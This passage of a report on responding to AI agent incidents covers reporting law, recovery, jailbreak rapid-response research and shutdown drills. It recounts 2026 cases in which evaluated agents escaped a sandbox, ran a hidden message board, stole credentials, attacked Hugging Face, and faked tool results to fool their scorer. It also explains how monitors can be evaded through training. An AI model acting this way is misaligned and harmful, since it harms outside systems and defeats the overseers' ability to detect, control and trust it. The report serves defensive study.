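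A useful clause would set a deadline for notice, such as 24 hours from a reasonable suspicion, and name an address that somebody watches at night. It should also define an incident to include harmful or unauthorised actions by the agent, whatever caused them. Many contracts require notice of a "security breach", and a vendor could argue that an agent confusing two addresses does not qualify.

The duty needs to run in the other direction too. The Article 73 deadline runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, so a deployer's delay could use up part of the provider's time. Another article requires deployers of high-risk systems to tell the provider immediately about a serious incident. Neither rule helps the supplier's vendor in December 2026, and only the contract obliges the supplier to call on Saturday.

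Confidentiality terms can interfere with incident reporting. If the vendor's contract forbids the supplier from disclosing agent transcripts, the supplier needs an exception for regulators and for responders at affected companies. The National Law Review article recommends reviewing confidentiality terms together with those on notice, cooperation and indemnity (a promise by one party to cover the other's losses).

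### Sharing information with other companies

Reporting an incident to a regulator does not by itself warn a company's competitors, who may be running the same agent. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body whose members develop advanced AI models, warns against using "incident reporting" and "information sharing" interchangeably. In its slides for the NIST workshop, the Forum adds that reporting goes one way, within a fixed time after an incident, while sharing goes in several directions and also covers weaknesses and threats that have not yet caused an incident. The Forum runs a sharing channel for its members and takes no part in mandatory reporting.

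Mixing information sharing with legal reporting can discourage sharing. Suppose a developer tells its competitors about a new way to hijack support agents, and the law treats that message as proof that the developer was aware of an incident. Its lawyers will probably tell it to stay silent next time. The Forum therefore advises lawmakers not to design sharing arrangements that trigger reporting duties by accident.

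CISA (2025) published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI-related cybersecurity incidents and weaknesses with its public-private partnership, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. It describes how CISA uses the information and which protections apply. According to Infosecurity Magazine, companies that report voluntarily through CISA's incident form can also ask for protection from public disclosure.

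### Early notice and the cost of mistakes

An early notice is most valuable when it can still protect somebody else. Suppose 40 electricity suppliers use the same vendor's agent, and the address fault reaches another of them every two days. An authority that warns them all one day after the first incident may prevent every later one, but if it learns of the fault on day 15, seven more suppliers have already cut off customers. Early notice protects other suppliers only if the authority passes the warning on. SC Media's opinion piece *One report, many missions* argues that people should judge the US system by what CISA does with the reports it receives, because a campaign often becomes visible only when someone combines information from several victims.

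CISA estimates that gathering the information and completing the form takes 30 minutes, according to Help Net Security. Working out which duties apply takes more work. SC Media describes companies dealing with several federal agencies, each with its own definitions and timelines, while they are still trying to contain an intrusion. At the electricity supplier, three reports are due between Saturday and Monday, and the engineers who have the information for them are also repairing the agent.

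One remedy is to let a single report satisfy several duties. The proposed US rule would excuse a company from reporting to CISA if it had already reported to another federal agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told reporters that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under several EU laws, including NIS2 and the GDPR. The proposal would also extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and require reports only for breaches likely to cause a high risk. Until it becomes law, companies have to plan for the 72-hour deadline and the lower risk threshold.

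In its slides, the Frontier Model Forum also warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. A hurried report can mislead, although the Forum's members also have an interest in longer deadlines because they would have to meet them. If the supplier wrongly announced on Saturday that hackers had cut off 6,000 homes, other suppliers might spend the weekend looking for an intruder and leave the faulty agent running. NIS2 reduces this danger by requiring very little in the first 24 hours and an explanation only in the final report. A duty to explain the cause within 72 hours would be much harder to defend.

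Too many reports cause harm, just as too many alerts do. If a regulator receives 1,000 notices a month, 20 of them matter, and each takes an hour to read, its staff spend 50 hours reading for each notice that matters. Raising the reporting threshold would save time but exclude some incidents that look minor at first. A better solution is to ask for severity and confidence in a standard form, so that the regulator can read the likely serious cases first and search the rest for patterns.

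Mistaken notices to the public are harder to correct than mistaken notices to a regulator. An organization can send the regulator a supplement, but a correction comes too late for a customer who has already changed bank accounts. People who receive many false warnings may also ignore the one that matters. The GDPR reflects this difference by requiring organizations to notify the regulator when there is a risk, but to notify individuals only when the risk is high.

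The shop should immediately tell the two customers whose details certainly leaked, whether or not the law requires it, because the stranger could use those details to impersonate the shop that same morning. The other 38 can wait a day or two while investigators check the lookups. If investigators still cannot tell from the logs whether those customers' details leaked, the shop should tell them that it does not know.

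## Restarting a system and testing the response

While the shop's investigators check the lookups, its agent can still draft replies, but staff have to send them by hand. Somebody has to decide when to give the agent its email tool back. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, Brennen (2026) of In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, points out that staff can need weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong. Brennen argues that every AI system needs a short-term containment plan for those weeks, written before deployment. The shop's draft-only mode would serve as such a plan, and it reduces the pressure to restart the agent before anyone has tested the repair.

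### From containment to normal service

One of the ten practices in the October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA covers recovery. The first five steps below apply the National Law Review's summary of that practice to the shop. The staged return at the end comes from ordinary software engineering practice.

1. Rebuild from a verified version. A laboratory restores the model's weights, the harness code, the container images (software packaged with its settings) and the tool configurations. The shop does not hold the weights, so it reinstalls its prompt, code and tool settings from copies that predate the attack, and clears the agent's memory.
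2. Repair the weakness. The operator patches any vulnerability that the agent exploited, or reports it to whoever can. The shop installs the address rule and removes the remaining poisoned tickets from the queue.
3. Confirm that the safeguards work. Staff test the monitors, logging, permission limits, shutdown mechanism and the list of network addresses that the agent may contact.
4. Replay the incident to check that the new controls would have caught it.
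5. Record the decision, the remaining risk and who accepted it. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies want organisations to resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk.
6. Restore access in stages. The agent first drafts emails for staff to approve, then sends them itself for 5% of tickets, and later for all of them.

Returning the system to service in stages limits the damage if the repair has failed. At 10,000 sessions a day, a fault that occurs once in 1,000 sessions would affect about ten customers a day at full service, but only one every two days at 5% of traffic. However, at 5% of traffic, staff would need days instead of hours to collect enough fault-free sessions to be fairly sure the fault has gone.

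Remnants of the incident may also become active again once the restrictions are lifted. Gruetzemacher warns that, in catastrophic cases, a contained AI system could leave dormant copies of itself on other devices. The shop's equivalent is a scheduled script that the agent left behind. For the same reason, the October guidance tells operators to remove hidden communication channels and backdoors in code.

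### Replaying the incident

A replay can test the controls alone or the whole system. To test the controls, staff feed them the recorded trajectory, including the request to email the stranger, and check that the address rule refuses it. A fixed rule needs only one pass, because the same input always gives the same result. A monitor that is itself a language model may give different verdicts on the same input, so staff have to repeat the test. Even 20 detections in 20 replays leave some doubt, because a monitor that misses one such case in seven would still catch all 20 about 5% of the time.

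To test the whole system, staff give the poisoned ticket to the agent in an isolated copy of the shop's software. The result is harder to interpret because the agent's behaviour varies between runs. If the agent ignores the planted line, the address rule has nothing to block, so the run does not test it. OpenAI's replay of failures by its long-running model had the same weakness.

Staff should also vary the attack. If the agent can update the email address on a customer's account, a new planted line could tell it to change the address first and then send the details there. The address rule would let that email through, even though it blocked the original attack. Requiring customers to use their old address to confirm any change would prevent this.

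### Restarting a training run

Resuming training after an incident, as OpenAI did in 2026, poses a further problem because training changes the model's behaviour. The October guidance calls for "training-safe recovery", which, according to the National Law Review, must neither reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident nor make future misbehaviour harder to detect.

When an agent gets around a restriction, completes its task and earns a reward, training can reinforce the workaround. If the developer repairs the restriction but continues from the latest version of the model, the model keeps whatever it has learned. The developer can avoid this by going back to a version saved before the incident and removing the rewarded attempts from the training data.

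Penalising an agent for behaviour that a monitor flags can make that behaviour harder to detect. Suppose an agent gets around a restriction 100 times during training, and the monitor flags 80 of those workarounds. If the developer penalises those 80 and the other 20 still earn their reward, training pushes the agent towards workarounds that the monitor misses. The monitor's alerts may then fall to zero while the behaviour continues. It is safer to change the training environment so that no workaround earns a reward, and to keep at least one monitor out of the reward calculation as an independent check.

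A provider that retrains a customer product on users' conversations or ratings could make the same mistakes. The shop does not train its model, so the warning applies to it only if its provider trains on the incident sessions.

### Turning a slow investigation into a fast safeguard

Staff can turn the findings of a week-long investigation into an automated check that runs in milliseconds. They collect examples of the attack, generate variants, and use both to write a rule or train a classifier, which they test for false alarms before release.

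Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied this process for jailbreaks in *Rapid Response*. Attackers had publicly broken even the best defences within hours of release, so the researchers proposed blocking whole classes of jailbreak after seeing a few examples. They assumed that a provider could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards but not in time to stop it.

Researchers used six attack strategies, such as writing a request in cipher or leading a model towards it over several turns. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variants asking for other harmful things, working from as little as one successful example of each strategy. Of five ways of using the variants to protect three models, retraining the classifier that screens prompts worked best. With one example per strategy, it reduced the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%, and of altered versions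 by 93.6%. The average success rate after retraining was about 1.3% with the full set of variants, compared with 12% without them.

Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. But Peng and colleagues drew the harmless requests for training and testing from the same public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and they acknowledge that the classifier may have partly adapted to it. They also warn that rapid response may be inadequate where a single answer can cause great harm, because an attack has to succeed before the defence can learn from it.

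Anthropic has since listed rapid response among its deployment measures, alongside real-time classifiers and offline monitoring. Lessons from attacks can also lead to a new design, as they did with the successor to Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) reports that testers attacked the new system for more than 1,700 hours, and no single attack got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model.

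*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) automated the start of the process. Its guardrail measures how far a prompt lies from its training prompts and updates itself when the distance passes a threshold. It typically reached its best performance against a new attack after two updates. But a harmful request in ordinary language may never pass the threshold.

In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system in commercial use at the security company Sangfor, where some of them work. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. AI agents then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training samples, discard faulty ones and retrain the guardrail. A typical round takes 16 hours: 2 for staff to confirm the threat and prepare the evidence, 5 to write the samples, 3 to check them and 6 to train. Some rounds need another 8 hours of corrective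 training. Sangfor's manual process took 40 to 90 hours. From April to June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats and passed staff the other, an attack in a language with little training data.

The company releases a new version of the guardrail only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. The score, known as F1, falls when the guardrail misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones. In each round, the company retrains the original base model on all the accumulated data, so staff can discard a bad version without carrying its errors forward. The results for two threats show why the tests must cover both kinds of error.

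| Threat | Version | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | Original | 43% | 18% |
| Help with gambling | Retrained | 99% | 1.5% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | Original | 97% | 67% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | Retrained | 98% | 1.7% |

The original guardrail caught almost all the role-play jailbreaks, but mainly because it blocked most role-play. Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard, and its trigger never fired on two kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language.

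These are the company's own figures, and the 16 hours exclude the time before anyone noticed the threat. When the system searches live traffic for unknown kinds of harm, it alerts staff only after 30 similar conversations accumulate. Staff still confirm every threat, partly because an attacker could otherwise feed the system misleading examples and corrupt the next version.

### Fitting the last incident too closely

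A safeguard may learn what an attack looks like rather than what makes it harmful. In tests by Peng and colleagues, filters that searched for text patterns worked well against familiar attacks, but they lost much more of their effectiveness against altered attacks than a retrained classifier did.

A system can score well on known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, found that jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65% across the systems it tested. It also warns that developers may increasingly make their systems refuse any prompt that resembles a known jailbreak. Such a system would do better on the benchmark even if it refused harmless requests in a familiar jailbreak format and answered harmful ones in a new format. The consortium may in future test separately whether systems refuse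 a prompt because of its format or because of its harmful content.

If the shop trained a classifier on its 40 poisoned tickets, which all contain the same line, the classifier might learn that wording. It would then block a customer who pasted the line into a complaint about phishing and miss the same instruction in another language. The shop should also train it on harmless tickets with similar wording, and keep some reworded attacks out of the training data for testing.

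The false-alarm test also needs enough cases. A classifier that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless tickets has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 300 such tickets without an error. With 10,000 sessions a day, it would block 100 customers daily. Before letting the classifier block anything, the shop can run it on live traffic and log what it would have blocked. AIR can write and activate a rule in under two minutes, which leaves no time for such a test unless a person delays the release.

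### Rehearsing before an incident

In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an invented incident. Brennen describes In-Q-Tel's version as a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detection tool while officials are using it to judge a video with serious geopolitical consequences. In-Q-Tel analyzed 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found that 95% involved no attacker. The sample predates today's agents, but the finding is a reason to rehearse malfunctions as well as attacks.

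A tabletop exercise tests whether people know who decides, whom to call and what they would need to find out. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes four sessions in which different participants advised the US president on the same fictional cyberattack, which turned out to be the work of rogue AI agents. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI agent, so repeating a scenario with different people helps show which decisions depend on an uncertain fact. The second exercise in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* tested a draft playbook with AI companies and infrastructure operators. SANS suggests rehearsing two or more serious incidents in the same week, which would expose a plan that relies on one expert for all of them. A tabletop exercise can't show whether the shutdown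 command works or how quickly a tired engineer would find it.

Engineers can test a live rollback in a quiet hour by moving a small share of real traffic to the previous version of the agent, timing the change, checking the answers and moving the traffic back. They may discover that the provider has retired the old model or that the old prompt no longer works with the current tools. According to the Russian-language summary *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), the October guidance calls for organisations to test their procedures for returning to normal service in advance. But a planned rollback starts with a known target and a prepared team, so it does not measure how long staff would take to identify a version without the fault. It also cannot show whether they could repair what the agent had already done to other systems.

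*Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, an opinion piece in Homeland Security News Wire, defines a stand-down drill as a test that an agent told to stand down can no longer access systems and has stopped all activity. An agent's reply that it has stopped is not enough, since its software may still be able to use tools. The article recommends that organisations run the drill on agents working as a team, and cites the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face together during an evaluation in July.

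The shop could run the drill in an isolated copy of its systems. Staff start 20 agents, let some create subagents and scheduled tasks, and order the whole group to stop. They then try every credential and search the receiving systems' logs for activity after the order. They have to keep watching until every stored permission has expired and the next scheduled task is past due, or they may miss an agent that resumes an hour later. Staff measure the time from the order to the last action by any agent. The drill cannot cover agents or credentials missing from the shop's inventory, and agents that stop in a drill might behave differently when pursuing a goal that a shutdown would prevent.

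### What to time

Five measures cover most of the response, as long as staff define the start and end of each before an incident.

| Time to | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The first harmful or unauthorised action occurs | A monitor or person identifies it |
| Decide | Someone or something has detected the incident | A person or rule orders a stop |
| Stop | The order goes out | The last harmful action occurs, according to the receiving systems' logs |
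| Notify | A person confirms the harm | Affected people and authorities receive a first notice |
| Restore | The harmful actions have stopped | Normal service resumes with the new controls |

Delays are hard to compare when time to detection and time to notification are combined. Among the laboratory cases in the Mitiga co-founder's TechRadar article, the 72-day delay ended with detection and the 84-day delay ended with notice to the victim, so shortening them requires different improvements.

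The median and longest response times are more useful than the average. If a company stops five incidents in 4, 6, 7 and 9 minutes and 11 hours, the average is 2 hours 17 minutes, which is not close to any of them. The median of 7 minutes is a typical response time, and the 11-hour incident is the one to investigate. Automatic and human responses need separate figures. If software makes 95 of 100 stops in one second each, the overall median is one second, however long people take to make the other five. Time to restore also needs to be reported with the number of repeat incidents, because a team can shorten it by skipping the checks before restart.

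All these figures leave out incidents that nobody has found. At the shop, investigators found the third email a week after the first two. Until then, the shop's records would have shown that it detected every leak the same night. Better detection can also make the figures look worse. Suppose a company detected four incidents after 5, 10, 15 and 30 minutes, a median of 12.5 minutes. A new monitor then uncovers two older incidents after 72 and 84 days. The median rises to 22.5 minutes, and the worst case rises from 30 minutes to 84 days.

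A company can estimate how much it is missing by planting harmless test incidents and counting how many its staff and monitors find. It can also compare two independent sources. If a monitor finds 12 incidents in three months and customer complaints reveal 10, of which the monitor had found 6, the monitor appears to catch about 60% of incidents:

estimated total = found by monitor × found through complaints ÷ found by both = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

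The company knows of 16 separate incidents, so about four remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because customers may also miss incidents that are too subtle for the monitor to catch.

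## Response times in the incidents of 2026

Companies rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to calculate how long a response took. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, carried out by OpenAI agents running in an internal evaluation with reduced safeguards, is an exception. Both companies published accounts, and three outside investigators studied the agents' transcripts.

The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can attack a piece of software through a specified weakness. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. The agents could still install software from an internal package server, and they used this server to get out of the sandbox. Many turned to it because they were stuck on a task. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among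 those 198.

### Warnings before the attack

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. In May, agents in training runs began using the package server as a message board to leave notes for one another. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not say whether the team told anyone.

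On Saturday 27 June, an automated security monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems. On-call staff then advised that the run could continue. They did not yet know that agents had gained administrator access to the server the previous evening. OpenAI does not explain the advice. The activity may have looked like part of the test, since a cybersecurity evaluation is supposed to produce attacks.

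The agents' traffic made the server unavailable late on 4 July, and another alert followed on Sunday 5 July. This time, the operations team found the administrator-level break-in. Staff took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server. They also reported the flaw to JFrog, the software's developer. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, so the repair appeared to work.

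The leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, which responders had identified eight days earlier. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt server, and later that day they set up a new message board. Some of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the old board was in use, and rebuilding the server could not remove what the model had learned from that training.

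### The attack of 11–13 July

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, agents first made a Hugging Face server reveal confidential settings, and at 16:07 they ran their first command on one. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrative access across several groups of servers.

None of OpenAI's three layers responded during the attack. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of agents' reasoning on internal coding work, so this monitoring was weakest in the evaluations, where the company had deliberately switched off other safeguards. Operations staff had no alert to investigate, and compliance staff did not know of any incident to report.

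The attack slowed before anyone cut the agents off. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that many of the agents' runs ended at the same time around the start of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator the investigators had identified. The investigators do not know why these runs ended. The remaining agents continued, and on 13 July they downloaded some of Hugging Face's private source code.

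Hugging Face's automated layer detected the intrusion. The company uses a language model to separate security signals from daily noise, and a correlation among several signals exposed the attack. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, roughly two days after the first disclosure, then fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a serious signal will now page a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that paging had been slower at weekends.

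### Finding out whose agents they were

By 16 July, Hugging Face's compliance work included publishing its disclosure, reporting the intrusion to law enforcement and advising users to replace their access tokens. The company knew that an AI agent system had carried out the attack but not which model powered the agents or who was running them.

Hugging Face's investigators used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial models, which refused because the logs contained real attack commands, so they ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on their own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that running the model locally kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Other responders could avoid the delay caused by refusals by choosing and testing a self-hosted model before an incident.

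The logs showed what the agents had done more clearly than why they had done it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously. But responders could not safely assume good intentions while the operator was unknown. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis, and asks why OpenAI is not facing criminal charges.

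On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible, although the evidence was already on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI might have found the connection that day by searching its agents' network traffic for Hugging Face's name. Any company whose agents might be able to reach the internet could routinely run a similar search when it learns of a suspected agent attack.

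OpenAI instead found the connection through a separate incident, in which agents attacked its own infrastructure. The main events of Sunday 19 July, in UTC, were:

- 12:03: the security monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual use of account permissions.
- 14:43: agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.
- 15:59: agents gain full control of a host machine.
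- 17:34: an agent solves the evaluation task it was originally given.
- 17:37: responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs.

The first stops came five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 agent-created administrator accounts and disabled 311 parts of the package server used for messages.

Later that day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face about the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. The preserved files let the two companies match the parts of the evidence each held.

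OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for the breach and announced this the next day. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) names GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

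OpenAI widened its pauses as it learned more. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and initially denied all outbound network access to jobs in the affected research environment. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down every job that used the research model's family, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it found and shut down another saved version from the same family. Fully stopping the models took ten days from the alert, partly because staff first had to find every copy in use.

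### How investigators reconstructed 1,200 agents' conduct

OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published their findings on 26 August. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher had spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and interviewed nine of its researchers in some depth. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed the agents' conduct.

1. They obtained the messages. OpenAI had copied about 20 million files and folders from the relevant part of the package server. About 1.2 million entries carried a marker that the agents put at the start of their messages. Many were fragments of larger files, and reassembling them left more than 70,000 messages and files.
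2. They obtained the transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196 from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.
3. They matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated these and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls.
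4. They measured what was missing. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.
5. They had AI agents read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text), and checked selected passages themselves.

The analysis used about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. It found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. While it was active, one agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Other coordinators became more active during the attack, so stopping that agent would probably not have ended the attack, and responders needed to stop the whole evaluation.

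OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but Wijk and the other investigators think they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents already had a way to generate the answers, but they thought the scorer might check their transcripts and disqualify them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not implemented that check. If the investigators are right about the motive, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack, though removing the impossible tasks might have.

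The findings warrant caution because the AI agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. One of the analysis agents described a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them deliberately. The US guidance of October 2026 recommends cross-checking with models from another family. Hugging Face had done this by using GLM-5.2, but only because the commercial models refused.

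The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence, faking tool results in at least 96 transcripts, apparently in small tests of a way to fool the scorer. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Both statements can be true only if they concern different logs or cases. Agents could also have edited the message data before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had gained enough access the day before, but the investigators thought significant edits unlikely.

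OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information. The agreed questions did not cover its safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. The investigators therefore did not check OpenAI's response times, which the company itself reported. A full independent investigation would also trace the behaviour to particular training runs and assess the planned repairs. METR says this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

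### Four other cases

Four more incidents in 2026 involved models in training or evaluation. Their dates come from secondary reports, and the table leaves unconfirmed dates blank.

| Incident | Onset | Detection | Containment | Notice to those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July at Hugging Face; alert on 19 July at OpenAI | 13 July at Hugging Face; from 19 July at OpenAI | 20 July |
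| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | | | 10 September |
| False tip from an Anthropic model to Philadelphia police | | 72 days after onset | | |
| Google's Gemini in three companies' systems | May | Confirmed in September | | |
| OpenAI agent contacting an outside chatbot | 20 September | About 12 minutes later | About two and a half hours after the alert | |

The Philadelphia delay ended with detection, while the 84-day Australian delay ended with notice to the government. A false tip is only a message, so it may not produce the unusual network activity that security tools look for. Without the date OpenAI discovered the access in the Australian case, nobody can tell how much of the delay came from slow detection and how much from slow notification. Most legal reporting deadlines could shorten only the time between detection and notification. In the Gemini case, four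 months is an upper limit on the time to detection, because Google may have suspected the intrusions well before it confirmed them.

These delays are also a poor guide to how often companies respond slowly. If a monitor stops an agent within a minute, there may be no outside victim to inform and little reason to publish anything. Even the Hugging Face case became public because the victim disclosed it, before OpenAI knew of its own role.

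Customer products may behave differently too. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its production instructions and surrounding software could reduce a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task to less than 1% of the original rate. A second model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. These results are OpenAI's own and concern the chance of an attack, not response speed. The three product incidents of 2025 took between 16 hours and 30 days to reach a first mitigation.

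### Where the time went

OpenAI's delay in July looks like a detection problem if measured from the first disclosure at Hugging Face, but like an escalation problem if measured from the agents' takeover of the package server. After the disclosure, OpenAI took more than eight days to raise an alert, then less than six hours to begin stopping the runs. The agents had taken over the server on the evening of 26 June, however, and the first alert came the next day, so about 95% of the 23 days between the takeover and the July stops came after that alert. OpenAI did intervene on 5 July, but then restarted the evaluations without knowing about all the agents' channels.

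The September case followed a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. Detection accounted for only 7% of the time before the run stopped, so a faster monitor could have saved at most 12 minutes. Control Room shortens only the last step, which comes after the stop order.

Weekend staffing may have contributed. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July and the September incident all fell on a Saturday or Sunday. OpenAI does not mention staffing as a cause, so the timing could be a coincidence.

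After stopping the September run, OpenAI paused training more widely, reportedly until 1 October, 11 days after the incident. In July, it had restarted its cybersecurity evaluations two days after discovering the break-in. The July repair blocked the routes that staff had found, but agents soon used another. OpenAI reportedly removed internet access before it resumed training in October. This is a broader precaution because it does not depend on finding each route, although it may rule out training tasks that need live websites.

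OpenAI set new time limits in its August report. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers. If both limits had applied on 19 July, responders would have paused the runs by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before agents read the 956 secrets.

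Less than a month after OpenAI published those limits, the September run continued well past an hour. If the alert was serious enough to page staff, OpenAI missed its target by about an hour and a half.

OpenAI also says that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. The company made this judgement after the attack, when it knew what to look for. The warning would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, on-call staff had an accurate alert and let the run continue. The new rule might not have changed that decision, because staff can still close an alert if they decide the behaviour is a normal part of the test.
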